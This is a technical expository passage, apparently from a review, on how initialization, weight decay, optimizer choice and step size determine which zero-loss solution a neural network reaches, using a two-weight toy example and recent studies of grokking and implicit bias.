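The kernel results assume that the gradients g(x), which act as the network's features, stay almost fixed during training. According to *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025), this normally requires hidden layers whose width goes to infinity, special scaling factors in the network, and weights that barely move from their initial values. In the rich regime the features change, so the decomposition may not hold.

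The results also require a loss that reaches its minimum at finite outputs, as squared error does. Cross-entropy with labels of exactly 0 or 1 fails this condition because it approaches zero only as the outputs go to infinity.

Part of the argument fails when the two-weight network is trained with cross-entropy loss. Suppose the training example (2, 1) now has the label "right", and write z for the network's output on it. The loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). Its gradient still points along (2, 1), so w₁ − 2w₂ keeps its starting value. But no finite weights bring the loss to zero, so there is no nearest perfect fit for training to reach, and z grows without bound.

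From the start (−1, 1), the output on (2, −1) is 0.6z − 2.4. Training with squared error would stop at z = 2, where the machine turns left on that input. Under cross-entropy, the output becomes positive and the machine turns right once z passes 4, when the network gives "right" a probability of about 98% on the training example. The part of the weights fixed by the starting point doesn't change, but the growing part outweighs it. The growing part contributes nothing on the input (1, −2), which is perpendicular to (2, 1), so the output there stays at −3.

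In a neural network, weights that keep growing also change the features. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) shows that fully connected and residual networks leave the kernel regime under cross-entropy, because their outputs on the training points must go to infinity. In practice training stops much earlier, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wide enough network might still be close to its starting weights then.

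Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, identify two conditions under which wide networks stay in the kernel regime even with cross-entropy: a penalty on the weights, and non-degenerate targets, meaning targets that a finite output can match. In a linear model, weight decay shrinks the null-space part of the starting weights toward zero, while a penalty on the distance from the starting weights preserves it.

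## Do practical networks remember their starting point?

In the kernel regime, a network keeps whatever part of its starting function the training data can't correct. Large starting weights favor this regime, while small ones favor the rich regime, in which the network can lose much of its starting function. In image networks trained with a standard recipe, the effect of the starting weights' size seems to disappear during training. There is much less evidence about whether the effect of the particular random values drawn for those weights also disappears.

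### How the scale of the start changes the solution

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved a small case exactly. Their model is linear in its input, but each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights:

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

All the weights start at the same value α, so every coefficient and the output start at zero, however large α is. Training uses squared error and infinitesimally small steps.

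We can apply this to the two-weight problem, where the training input is (2, 1) and the target is 2. A perfect fit requires 2β₁ + β₂ = 2, the same line as before. But the gradient for each weight is now proportional to the weight itself, so the weights grow or shrink exponentially. Solving the equations gives

βᵢ = 2α² sinh(xᵢν)

where x is the training input and ν is a single number that grows during training until the output matches the target. The function sinh is almost a straight line near zero and exponential further out.

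If α is large, a tiny ν is enough. The coefficients then grow in proportion to x₁ and x₂ and end at (0.8, 0.4), as they would in an ordinary linear model trained from zero. If α is small, ν has to become large. Because x₁ is twice x₂, the exponential then makes β₁ grow much faster than β₂, so β₁ gets close to 1 while β₂ is still near zero.

For any number of inputs, Woodworth and colleagues prove that if training reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one with the smallest value of

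α² · [q(β₁/α²) + q(β₂/α²) + …], with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

For large α, this is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. As α goes to zero, it becomes proportional to the sum of their absolute values, which favors solutions with few nonzero coefficients.

The weights can also start at different sizes. In the last column below, u₂ and v₂ start three times as large as u₁ and v₁.

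| α | Output on (2, −1), equal start | Output on (2, −1), unequal start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | −0.77 |
| 1 | 1.21 | −0.77 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.82 |
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 1.98 |

All ten models fit the training example perfectly. At large scales, the proportions of the starting weights determine whether the output on (2, −1) is positive or negative. At small scales, the proportions have little effect, even though the training data don't determine this output, and both starts lead to (1, 0), the solution that copies x₁. Woodworth and colleagues prove this for the model in the limit of small α. They report a similar pattern in ReLU networks, where changing the distribution of the starting weights didn't change behavior in the rich regime.

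Starting with small weights slows training, because the gradient vanishes as all weights approach zero. Some problems also need an exponentially small α before the solution comes close to the smallest sum of absolute values, although a model that uses cubes instead of squares comes close at a much larger α. But a small start can greatly reduce the number of examples needed when few inputs matter. If only r of d inputs affect the target, that number is roughly proportional to r·log d with a small start and to d with a large one.

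Width also matters. In a related model that multiplies two matrices, Woodworth and colleagues show that a wide enough network can stay in the kernel regime even if its initial output shrinks to zero. In their experiments with deep ReLU networks, the usual starting scales were at the edge of the kernel regime, so we can't predict from theory alone which behavior to expect in practice.

### Memory in the weights without memory in the outputs

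In an ordinary linear model, training ends at the zero-loss weights nearest the start, but this is generally not true even of the model built from squared weights.

Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) found a nonlinear network for which the simple rule holds, in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it, and the output is the average of these squares. A "teacher" network of the same kind, with p* hidden units, supplies the targets for a "student" with p units. The student trains on each example only once, in very small steps.

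If the student has at least as many units as the teacher, its zero-error solutions form a surface of dimension pp* − p*(p* + 1)/2, where p is the number of student units and p* the number of teacher units. For six student units and three teacher units, the dimension is 12. The student ends at the point on this surface closest to its starting weights. The proof uses a matrix, computed from the overlaps between student and teacher units, that stays constant during training and determines the endpoint. In numerical solutions of the training equations, the student reached the predicted endpoint, and students with other random starting weights reached different points with zero error.

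This apparently perfect memory of the initialization has no effect on the network's behavior. For example, suppose a student has two units with weights (cos θ, sin θ) and (−sin θ, cos θ). The average of the two squares is (x₁² + x₂²)/2 for every angle θ, so θ can preserve information about the start without affecting any output. The other perfect solutions also give identical outputs on every input. An experiment that compared only the weights would find a strong dependence on the start, even though the outputs don't depend on it.

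### Image networks at 25 starting scales

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, looked for memory of initialization in network performance instead. They trained ResNet-9, an image network with about 6.6 million weights, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They multiplied the usual random starting weights by 25 different factors, from 0.1 to 2.5, and used ten seeds for each. They did this with five optimizers and five batch sizes, training 6,250 networks in total. They measured memory by the spread, the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst starting scales.

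Each network trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data) with a low initial learning rate (step size) of 0.001. With plain SGD and 128 images per batch, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a drop of 26.5 points before rounding. Training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every scale. Test accuracy was already down to 67.5% at the ordinary scale of 1, so the drop isn't limited to unusual starting points.

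Das and colleagues tested the network from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, but this choice doesn't explain the result. At the final epoch, validation accuracy still differed by 24 points between the two extreme scales. Longer training, to 5,000 epochs, still left a spread of about 26 points, although this check used a single seed and five scales.

Networks trained with other methods depended much less on their starting point. Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, had a spread of 4.3 points at the same batch size. Two other optimizers, AdamW and Muon, had spreads of 4.7 and 4.0 points. A tenfold higher learning rate and a strong penalty on large weights also made SGD less dependent on the starting point, reducing its spread to 0.3 points.

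Das and colleagues tested a standard, well-tuned recipe that combines SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, momentum (which carries part of each step over to the next), weight decay, and randomly cropped and flipped images. It reached 94.2% test accuracy from both the smallest and the largest starting scale, the only two they tested with this recipe. This matches the experiments of Liu and colleagues, in which common safeguards removed most of the harm from a deliberately bad start.

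With low-learning-rate SGD and large starting weights, the deeper ResNet-56 often failed to fit the training images. At the largest scale and batch size 128, its training accuracy was only about 61%. ResNet-56's spread of 24.2 points therefore partly reflects failed training rather than a choice among interpolating solutions.

The ResNet-9 result is also harder to interpret because these networks use BatchNorm, which rescales the signals inside the network. If we multiply all the weights in a layer by 25, the BatchNorm after it cancels the change, so the starting scale has little effect on the initial function, but it has a large effect on training. The layer's gradient becomes 25 times smaller while its weights become 25 times larger, so each early SGD step changes the layer 625 times less in relative terms. A network with large initial weights can then fit the data while keeping more of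 its random features. This is consistent with a kernel regime, but the spread in accuracy doesn't measure how much of the initial function remains after training.

### Three clocks for forgetting

Why did 5,000 epochs make so little difference? Das and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on the accumulated strength of certain side effects of training, which the number of epochs measures badly. They propose three running totals, or "clocks". Write η for the learning rate at each step, B for the batch size and λ for the strength of weight decay:

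- **SGD noise:** the sum of η² over all steps, divided by B.
- **Weight decay:** λ times the sum of η.
- **Adaptive optimizers such as Adam:** the sum of η.

The reasoning comes from a network with two weights, a and b, that multiply each other. The loss is (ab − 1)², and its gradient is gb for a and ga for b, where g = 2(ab − 1). With infinitesimal steps, a² and b² both change at the rate −2gab, so their difference D = a² − b² never changes. If training starts at (1, 6), D is −35 and training ends near (0.17, 5.92), far from the smallest perfect solution, (1, 1).

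With an ordinary step of size η, the update multiplies D by 1 − η²g². D now shrinks, but only at a rate proportional to η², and it stops shrinking at a perfect fit because g is zero there. Small batches keep D shrinking because different batches pull the weights in slightly different directions even when the average gradient is zero. The variance of this noise is proportional to 1/B, and the resulting decay of D gives the SGD clock.

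Weight decay shrinks a and b directly, so D shrinks at a rate proportional to λη per step. Adaptive optimizers can give a and b different step sizes. The changes in a² and b² then no longer cancel, and D can move at a rate proportional to η, though not necessarily toward zero. In one demonstration on this loss, Adam without batch noise moved D from −35 to about −27 and stopped there, while Adam with noisy batches brought it close to zero.

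We can check the SGD clock against the reported spreads for ResNet-9 without weight decay. For the values below, we ignore the gradual decrease in learning rate during the 300-epoch runs, as Das and colleagues do in their estimates.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | SGD clock | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
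| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

The spread barely changes until the clock passes about 1, then falls sharply. Several rows come from a single seed, but the overall pattern is clear. Raising the learning rate tenfold advances this clock a hundredfold, while training ten times longer advances it only tenfold.

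The weight-decay clock also predicts the spread well. At batch size 128, a learning rate of 0.01 with λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.001 with λ = 0.01 both give a clock value of 0.94, and their spreads are similar, at 17.4 and 18.5 points respectively. When the clock reaches 4.7, the spread is below 1 point.

These are good signs that the clocks work as rules of thumb, but the proofs cover only linear networks. Das and colleagues say they have no theorem for ResNets with BatchNorm. The two-weight derivation also shares the limitation of the quadratic network. Since ab is 1 at every perfect fit, D affects the weights but not the output. The derivation explains how quickly a trace of the starting point can disappear from the weights, but the link to test accuracy is empirical.

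### Scale is only one part of the start

The starting point may still influence the trained network even when the spread is zero. Das and colleagues averaged accuracy over ten seeds at each scale before comparing scales, which largely cancels differences between individual random draws. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since two networks can both score 94.2% and make different mistakes.

They also tested only on CIFAR-10 images, which come from the same source as the training images. A test like this would miss the effect of the different starting weights on the four two-weight networks, because those networks disagree only on inputs where x₁ is not twice x₂. The standard recipe might erase this kind of effect in ResNets too, since weight decay does so in a linear model, but showing this would require comparing individual ResNets on inputs unlike the training images.

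*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a statistical fingerprint in a language model's random starting weights. After the models were trained on about 10 billion tokens (pieces of text), a test could still match each one to its own starting weights, with p-values below 0.01. Models with different starting weights kept different fingerprints even when they were trained on the same data in the same order, and the fingerprints persisted through further training on other data sets.

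*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell models apart by the text they wrote, even when the models differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of their training data. The differences due to data order shrank over training runs of up to a trillion tokens.

These results make it unlikely that large-scale training erases every trace of the starting point. But a classifier can detect small statistical patterns, such as a slight preference for certain words, that never change the substance of an answer. Being able to tell two models apart this way is therefore weak evidence that they would act differently in an unfamiliar situation.

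## Which solution does weight decay choose?

Under squared error, plain gradient descent stops once a network fits its training data perfectly, because the gradient of the loss is then zero. Weight decay keeps pulling every weight toward zero, and along a flat direction the loss doesn't counteract that pull. The network therefore keeps moving through the set of zero-loss solutions, and its behavior on unfamiliar inputs can change long after the training loss has settled. Gradient noise can cause a similar drift, but weight decay does so even without noise.

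### A fast fit and a slow drift

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved what happens when the decay is weak. They describe training with infinitesimal steps by

rate of change of w = −∇F(w) − λw

where F is the training loss and λ is the strength of the decay. As λ goes to zero, training splits into two phases:

1. Over any fixed stretch of time, the weights follow the path they would take without decay. If that path leads to the zero-loss set, they arrive there.
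2. At times of order 1/λ, the weights slide along the set. At each moment they move in the direction, among those that stay on the set, that lowers the weight norm (the distance from the origin) fastest.

We can work this out exactly for the two-weight network. Trained from (−1, 1) without decay, it ends at (0.2, 1.6), which is the shortest solution (0.8, 0.4) plus a null-space part of (−0.6, 1.2). Decay multiplies the null-space part by e^(−λt). It barely affects the rest, because shrinking that would raise the loss. The null-space part contributes −2.4 to the output on (2, −1), so after the fit

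output on (2, −1) ≈ 1.2 − 2.4·e^(−λt)

For λ = 0.01, training goes as follows.

| Time t | Weights | Training loss | Output on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 1) | 9 | −3 |
| 1 | (0.21, 1.59) | 0.000005 | −1.18 |
| 69 | (0.50, 1.00) | 0.000004 | about 0 |
| 300 | (0.77, 0.46) | 0.000004 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.000004 | 1.20 |

If the output steers a machine, the machine switches from turning left to turning right near t = 69, when half of the null-space part is left. The switch is not visible in the training loss. With a step size of 0.05, the fit takes about 20 steps and the switch happens after about 1,390.

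The other three starts from the earlier table also end near (0.8, 0.4), so the four networks that disagreed about (2, −1) eventually agree.

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, independently reached a similar result and explained it by proving that, near a smooth part of the zero-loss set, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to the set. The angle gets closer to 90 degrees as the weights get closer to the set. Weight decay pulls the weights partly perpendicular to the set and partly along it. A tiny training error is enough to balance the perpendicular pull, but nothing balances the pull along the set.

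### What the theorem assumes

Boursier and colleagues assume that the loss has three continuous derivatives and no infinitely fine wiggles. ReLU networks don't meet the first condition because ReLU has a kink at zero, but a small ReLU network in their experiments drifted in the same way.

The weights must also stay bounded when there is no decay. This excludes cross-entropy on data the network can classify perfectly, since the weights then grow without limit.

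Finally, the set that training reaches must be a smooth surface of local minima, and the nonzero curvatures across it must all exceed some fixed positive number. The loss (w₁w₂)² violates this condition where its lines of minima cross. λ must therefore be small compared with the smallest nonzero curvature, which is hard to satisfy in a network with many sloppy directions.

The theorem guarantees only that the drifting weights approach points where no small movement along the set lowers the norm to first order. These points may not have the smallest norm in the set. A curved set can have several of them, and which one the network reaches can then depend on the starting weights.

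### Decay turns a large start into a small one

The smallest-norm solution also depends on how the network is built. In the model βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² from the previous section, training without decay from weights of size α gave βᵢ = 2α² sinh(xᵢν). Decay multiplies every weight by an extra factor of e^(−λt), which gives

βᵢ = 2(α·e^(−λt))² sinh(xᵢν)

Once the model has fit the data, its solution at time t is almost exactly the one it would have reached without decay from a starting scale of α·e^(−λt). A model that begins in the kernel regime with α = 10 and λ = 0.01 outputs 1.20 on (2, −1) just after fitting. At t = 461, its effective starting scale is 0.1 and the output is 1.81. At t = 691, the scale is 0.01 and the output is 1.98, close to the 2 that a network copying x₁ would output. With the unequal start from the same table, the outputs at the same three stages are −0.77, 0.58 and 1.82.

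The remaining training error drives this change. It is tiny, but it pushes u₁ twice as hard as u₂ because x₁ is twice x₂ in the training data. The push on u₁ is just enough to offset weight decay, but the push on u₂ is too weak, so u₂ shrinks toward zero.

Boursier and colleagues explain the result in terms of the weight norm. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces given coefficients equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, so lowering the weight norm has the same effect as starting from small weights. By the same argument, lowering the norm favors low rank when a matrix is written as a product of two others. They tested this on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with half its entries hidden. Training fitted the visible entries by about t = 1 but got the hidden ones wrong. By about t = 10,000, all but three of the singular values (the strengths of the matrix's independent components)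 had decayed, and the product matched the true matrix.

### Grokking

In the matrix experiment, predictions became good long after the fit was perfect. Researchers call this late generalization grokking. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 for small networks learning modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If the divisor is 37, 20 + 30 gives 13. The network trains on some of the possible sums and learns all of those, but it fails on the rest for thousands of steps before it gets them right.

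Musat explains grokking as a drift along the zero-loss set, and begins with a model almost identical to the two-weight network. The model must learn addition from one training example, with input (1, 1) and target 2. Its weights start at (−1, 1) and reach about (0, 2) within ten steps, where they fit the example. Weight decay then moves them to about (1, 1) over the next few hundred steps, where the model adds any two numbers correctly.

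Musat simulated only the drift along the zero-loss set for a network with 512 hidden units, trained on 70% of the pairs for addition modulo 37. At every step, the simulation set the second layer to the smallest weights that fitted the training data exactly, then moved the first layer to lower the total norm, so the training loss stayed at zero throughout. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, and the first layer developed the circular number patterns that ordinary trained networks use for this task. This is strong evidence that lowering the norm along the zero-loss set is enough to produce grokking. Musat also trained small networks normally and found that their updates matched the predicted direction most closely during the late rise in test accuracy.

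A smooth drift can produce a sudden jump in accuracy, because a classifier's answer changes only when one output overtakes another. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, point out that accuracy rises sharply if this happens for many test examples at about the same time. They trained 7,560 networks on modular addition across a grid of learning rates and decay strengths. When decay was weak, the time to generalize was roughly proportional to 1/(learning rate × decay), as the drift account predicts. Very strong decay prevented the networks from fitting the data. It does the same to the two-weight network, whose training output settles at 1 instead of 2 when λ = 10.

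We can't tell what is happening inside a network from the timing alone. Pracher and colleagues note that in linear models, whose features never change, the timing depends on the learning rate and weight decay in the same way.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests this more directly by comparing learning rules on the same task. Some of the rules use a signal other than the true gradient, which can keep weight in the flat directions despite the decay. When one rule included a fixed signal of this kind, the network fitted the training set, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. When the signal faded or kept changing, the network grokked. Across nine configurations with three seeds each, the amount of weight left in the flat directions completely separated the networks that generalized from those that didn't.

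### Grokking without weight decay

Networks can also learn modular addition without weight decay. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained a two-layer network on 80% of the sums without decay, and it reached perfect test accuracy. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking with the Adam optimizer and no decay while the weight norm rose continuously, so grokking does not require a falling norm.

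Hwang and Park argue that the symmetries of the task are the main reason the network generalizes. Since a + b equals b + a, a network that has seen one order in training can learn to treat the other the same way. In their experiments, test accuracy became perfect once violations of such symmetries fell below a certain level. They think weight decay matters less, and that it mainly simplifies the network's internal representation afterwards. They also object that a preference for small weights can't explain why the solution takes its particular form. This is partly fair, but weight decay minimizes the norm among solutions that fit the data, so the data's symmetries can also shape the result of the drift.

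Training with cross-entropy is another way a network can generalize late without weight decay. In the earlier cross-entropy example, growing weights eventually made the output on (2, −1) positive. Starting from (−1, 1), the network classifies its training example correctly from t = 0.33, but its output on (2, −1) takes about 36 times as long to become positive, until about t = 11.8, and the norm rises throughout.

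The theorems of Musat and of Boursier and colleagues leave such cases out, so they don't conflict with the experiments. Boursier and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking in regression tasks does require weight decay. In classification, decay tends to make grokking earlier and sharper. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives decay a larger role, describing it as a threshold for forming the wave-like patterns that two-layer networks use to solve modular addition.

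With other optimizers, the weights can move far while cross-entropy hardly changes. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) combined weight decay with updates that had a fixed length however small the gradient was. In 20 runs, the training loss varied by less than 8% between updates 4,500 and 12,000, while accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90%.

### Inputs that are always zero

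Weight decay is the only thing that changes some weights during training. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every training image. Their value is zero, so the first-layer weights attached to them never affect the network's output on any training image. The gradient of the loss for these weights is therefore exactly zero at every step, regardless of the network's depth or the loss function.

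Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues call these dead pixels in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). When they trained a single network with a penalty on the weight norm, the weights on dead pixels ended near zero, so noise in the corners of a test image had little effect on the network's output. Without the penalty, those weights stay at their random initial values and pass the noise into the network. They also found that Adam and another adaptive optimizer behaved much like SGD in this respect.

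Suppose 100 dead pixels have value 1 in a test image, and the random weights from these pixels to a hidden unit have a standard deviation of 0.04. The unit's input then shifts by a random amount with standard deviation 0.4. If weight decay has shrunk the weights to 2% of their starting size, the standard deviation of the shift is 0.008.

Dead pixels are the simplest case of a linear dependence, a linear relation that every training input satisfies. The two-weight network has one too, because x₁ − 2x₂ is always zero in training. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, for any such relation, the norm penalty makes the matching combination of first-layer weights zero at the optimum. The network then doesn't respond when a test input breaks the relation. In their experiment on MNIST, a single trained network was very robust to noise added along the 50 directions in which the training images vary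 least.

Convolutional networks reuse the same weights at every position in an image, so no weight applies only to a corner pixel. A similar result holds for them if the small patches their first layer processes satisfy a linear relation.

### How much does decay remove in practice?

When a weight receives no gradient, each step at learning rate η and weight decay λ multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, so about e^(−ηλs) of it remains after s steps. Das and colleagues call the exponent the "weight-decay clock." It differs enormously between a long training run on images and a short fine-tuning run with typical settings.

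| | Long image training | Short fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 78,000 | 1,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| ηλs | 3.9 | 0.0001 |
| Fraction of the initial weight left | 2% | 99.99% |
| Steps needed to halve a weight | 13,900 | 6.9 million |

The first column corresponds to about 200 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128, and weight decay removes nearly all of the starting value in that time. In the second column it removes almost none of it, so whatever pretraining left in directions the new data don't affect is still there after fine-tuning.

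These figures depend on the optimizer settings. Image training usually lowers the learning rate over time, and if the average is half the initial value, 14% is left instead of 2%. Momentum speeds up the decay. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) gives a decay rate per step of about ηλ/(1 − β) for momentum β, which is ten times faster at the common value of 0.9. At a constant learning rate, the long training run would then leave essentially nothing.

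The figures in the fine-tuning column are for decay that acts directly on the weights, as in AdamW. Ordinary Adam with the penalty added to the gradient behaves differently because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size. A weight whose only gradient comes from the penalty then shrinks by roughly the learning rate at every step, almost regardless of λ. Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, it shrinks by about 0.01, which is half its size if it starts at 0.02.

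The decay calculation is exact, apart from rounding, for a weight with no gradient and for the null space of a linear model. Other flat directions in a neural network change direction as the weights move, so for them the calculation gives only the time scale.

### When is the smallest-norm solution the intended one?

Boursier and colleagues stress that their theorem concerns optimization and doesn't by itself imply any improvement on test data. For a linear model, the smallest-norm solution is a linear combination of the training inputs, so it matches the intended rule if and only if the intended weights are also such a combination.

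Musat's example meets this condition because the weights for addition, (1, 1), are the same as the training input. If the intended rule had been to double the second number, the weights would have been right immediately after the fit, at (0, 2), and decay would then have made them wrong. Decay also causes errors in the two-weight problem if the intended rule is to copy x₁. The network trained from (3, 1) first reaches (1, 0), where it is correct on every input. Decay then moves it to (0.8, 0.4), where its output on (2, −1) is 1.2 instead of 2.

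Weight decay still helps on average when the starting weights are random, because it removes the error that their null-space component adds. It is less likely to help when the starting weights come from pretraining and contain useful information.

The smallest-norm solution also depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose we record x₂ in units ten times smaller, so that the training input becomes (2, 10) and the old test input (2, −1) becomes (2, −10). The data carry the same information, but x₂ now needs a much smaller weight to produce a given output, and the smallest-norm linear solution is about (0.04, 0.19). On the test input it outputs −1.85, and the machine turns left instead of right. The model built from squared weights, which had copied x₁, now uses x₂ instead. Weight decay favors rules that need only small weights, and which rules those are depends on the architecture and on how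 strongly each feature appears in the input.

Even ignoring an input that was always zero during training can be the wrong choice. It makes sense for noise in the corner of a photograph, but suppose the delivery robot has an emergency signal that stayed off throughout training. Enough weight decay would make the robot ignore the signal and drive on, whereas without decay its response would depend on its random starting weights.

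## How do the optimizer, step size and batch size choose among solutions?

The optimizer, which turns gradients into steps, can change which solution a network reaches even without weight decay. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size, so weights with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. Sign descent is a simpler version that moves every weight by the same amount per step, in whichever direction lowers the loss.

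In the two-weight network, the gradient for w₁ is always twice the gradient for w₂ because the training input is (2, 1). Gradient descent from (0, 0) therefore moves w₁ twice as fast as w₂ and ends at (0.8, 0.4). Sign descent moves both weights equally and ends at (2/3, 2/3) if the step size shrinks over time. Adam divides each gradient by that gradient's typical size, which cancels the factor of two, so it ends there too, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in its formula.

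| Start | Output on (2, −1), gradient descent | Output on (2, −1), sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| (−1, 1) | −1.2 | −2 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 3.33 |
| (−2, 1) | −2 | −3.33 |

Sign descent keeps w₁ − w₂ at its starting value, while gradient descent keeps w₁ − 2w₂ at its starting value. If each starting weight has a standard deviation of 1, the machine ends up turning left on (2, −1) in about 36% of sign-descent runs and about 25% of gradient-descent runs.

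Sign descent also produces a model that depends more on the weaker feature, x₂, than gradient descent does. After gradient descent from (0, 0), x₁ contributes 1.6 of the training output of 2 and x₂ contributes 0.4, a ratio of 4 to 1. After sign descent from the same point, the contributions are 1.33 and 0.67, a ratio of 2 to 1. The contributions are proportional to the squares of the input values under gradient descent and to the values themselves under sign descent.

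### Two kinds of margin

With cross-entropy, the weights of a classifier that fits its data keep growing, and only their direction can settle. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction gradient descent approaches in a linear classifier. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The data are linearly separable, meaning that some weights classify every training example correctly.
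- The loss is smooth, always falls as an output becomes more correct, and has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does.
- The step size is below a limit that depends on the loss and the data.

The starting weights can be anything. To state the result, flip the sign of all inputs in one class, so that a correct answer always means a positive output. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ·log t + remainder

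where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives an output of at least 1 on every training example. For almost all data sets the remainder stays bounded, so the direction of w approaches that of ŵ. This is the direction with the largest margin: its decision boundary is as far as possible, in ordinary Euclidean distance, from the nearest training example.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail, so an example with a large output z contributes a gradient proportional to about e^(−z). As the weights grow, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and the weights line up with a combination of those examples.

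This takes a very long time. The error in the direction shrinks like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss itself falls much faster, like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues suggest that the slow convergence of the direction is why further training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors.

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam, in the same kind of model, approaches the direction that maximizes the smallest training output relative to the largest single weight (the max norm) instead of the Euclidean length. The theorem assumes that Adam uses the whole training set at every step and that no weight starts with a gradient of exactly zero. The step sizes must shrink toward zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite, and they must meet a further mild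 condition on how they shrink.

Adam can also get there faster, because it divides by the gradient's size, which keeps its steps from shrinking as the loss falls. With the best step-size schedule that Zhang, Zou and Cao consider, halving their bound on the remaining gap takes roughly eight times as many steps.

Suppose the training input (2, 1) has the label "right". The classifier's weights approach the direction (2, 1) under gradient descent and (1, 1) under Adam. Both classifiers eventually label the input (2, −1) "right", but gradient descent's classifier labels (2, −3) "right" and Adam's labels it "left".

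Adam's formula normally includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero, and this constant can reverse the result for Adam. Once the gradients are small enough, the constant dominates the denominator, so all weights get the same scaling and Adam behaves like gradient descent. Zhang, Zou and Cao cite a 2022 proof that Adam with the constant ends at the solution with the largest Euclidean margin. They reply that people seldom train until the gradients are that small. That seems right, but the result in practice then depends on when training stops.

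Batch size can also affect which solution Adam reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam, using one example per step, provably reaches the largest Euclidean margin. On other data, it can reach the max-norm margin or something else. By contrast, Signum (sign descent with momentum) reaches the max-norm margin at any batch size.

The corresponding theorems for neural networks are weaker. They show that training approaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, but very different networks can meet these conditions. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in which a linear rule and a nonlinear one both meet them, for both the Euclidean norm and the max norm, so the theorems don't determine which rule either optimizer learns.

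### Large steps exclude sharp solutions

Gradient descent can only settle at a solution if the valley around it is not too sharp for the step size. Suppose the weights are a distance d from a minimum, along a direction with curvature h. The gradient there is hd, so a step of size η changes the distance to

(1 − ηh)·d

If h is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it on the other side. The step-size limit in the theorem of Soudry and colleagues comes from the same condition and equals 2 divided by an upper bound on the curvature.

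In the two-weight network, the curvature across the line of solutions is 10 everywhere. Step sizes below 0.2 can reach any of the solutions and step sizes above 0.2 can reach none, so the step size doesn't favor one over another. It can do so in the model βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², because there the curvature varies. At a perfect fit, it is at least

8·(4|β₁| + |β₂|)

The curvature is 32 for the solution that copies x₁ and 16 for the one that doubles x₂. With a step size of 0.1, training can settle only where the curvature is below 20, so β₁ must be below 0.25 and the output on (2, −1) must be below −1.

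Training this model from α = 0.1 with infinitesimal steps gave an output of 1.81 on (2, −1). With a step size of 0.1 and the same data, architecture and starting weights, training reaches a different solution. The weights first approach a solution that relies on x₁, but it is too sharp for them to stay there at this step size. They oscillate across the valley for about a hundred steps and settle near (0.22, 1.57), where the output on (2, −1) is about −1.1, so the machine turns left instead of right.

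The flatter solution relies on x₂ because x₂ is the weaker feature. A small change in a weight on a strong feature changes the output a lot, so relying on strong features produces high curvature. Flatness therefore doesn't guarantee good behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which found that flatter solutions can do better on familiar data, but that flatness may not predict performance after the data shifts and can even accompany worse performance.

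### Noise moves the weights along the flat directions

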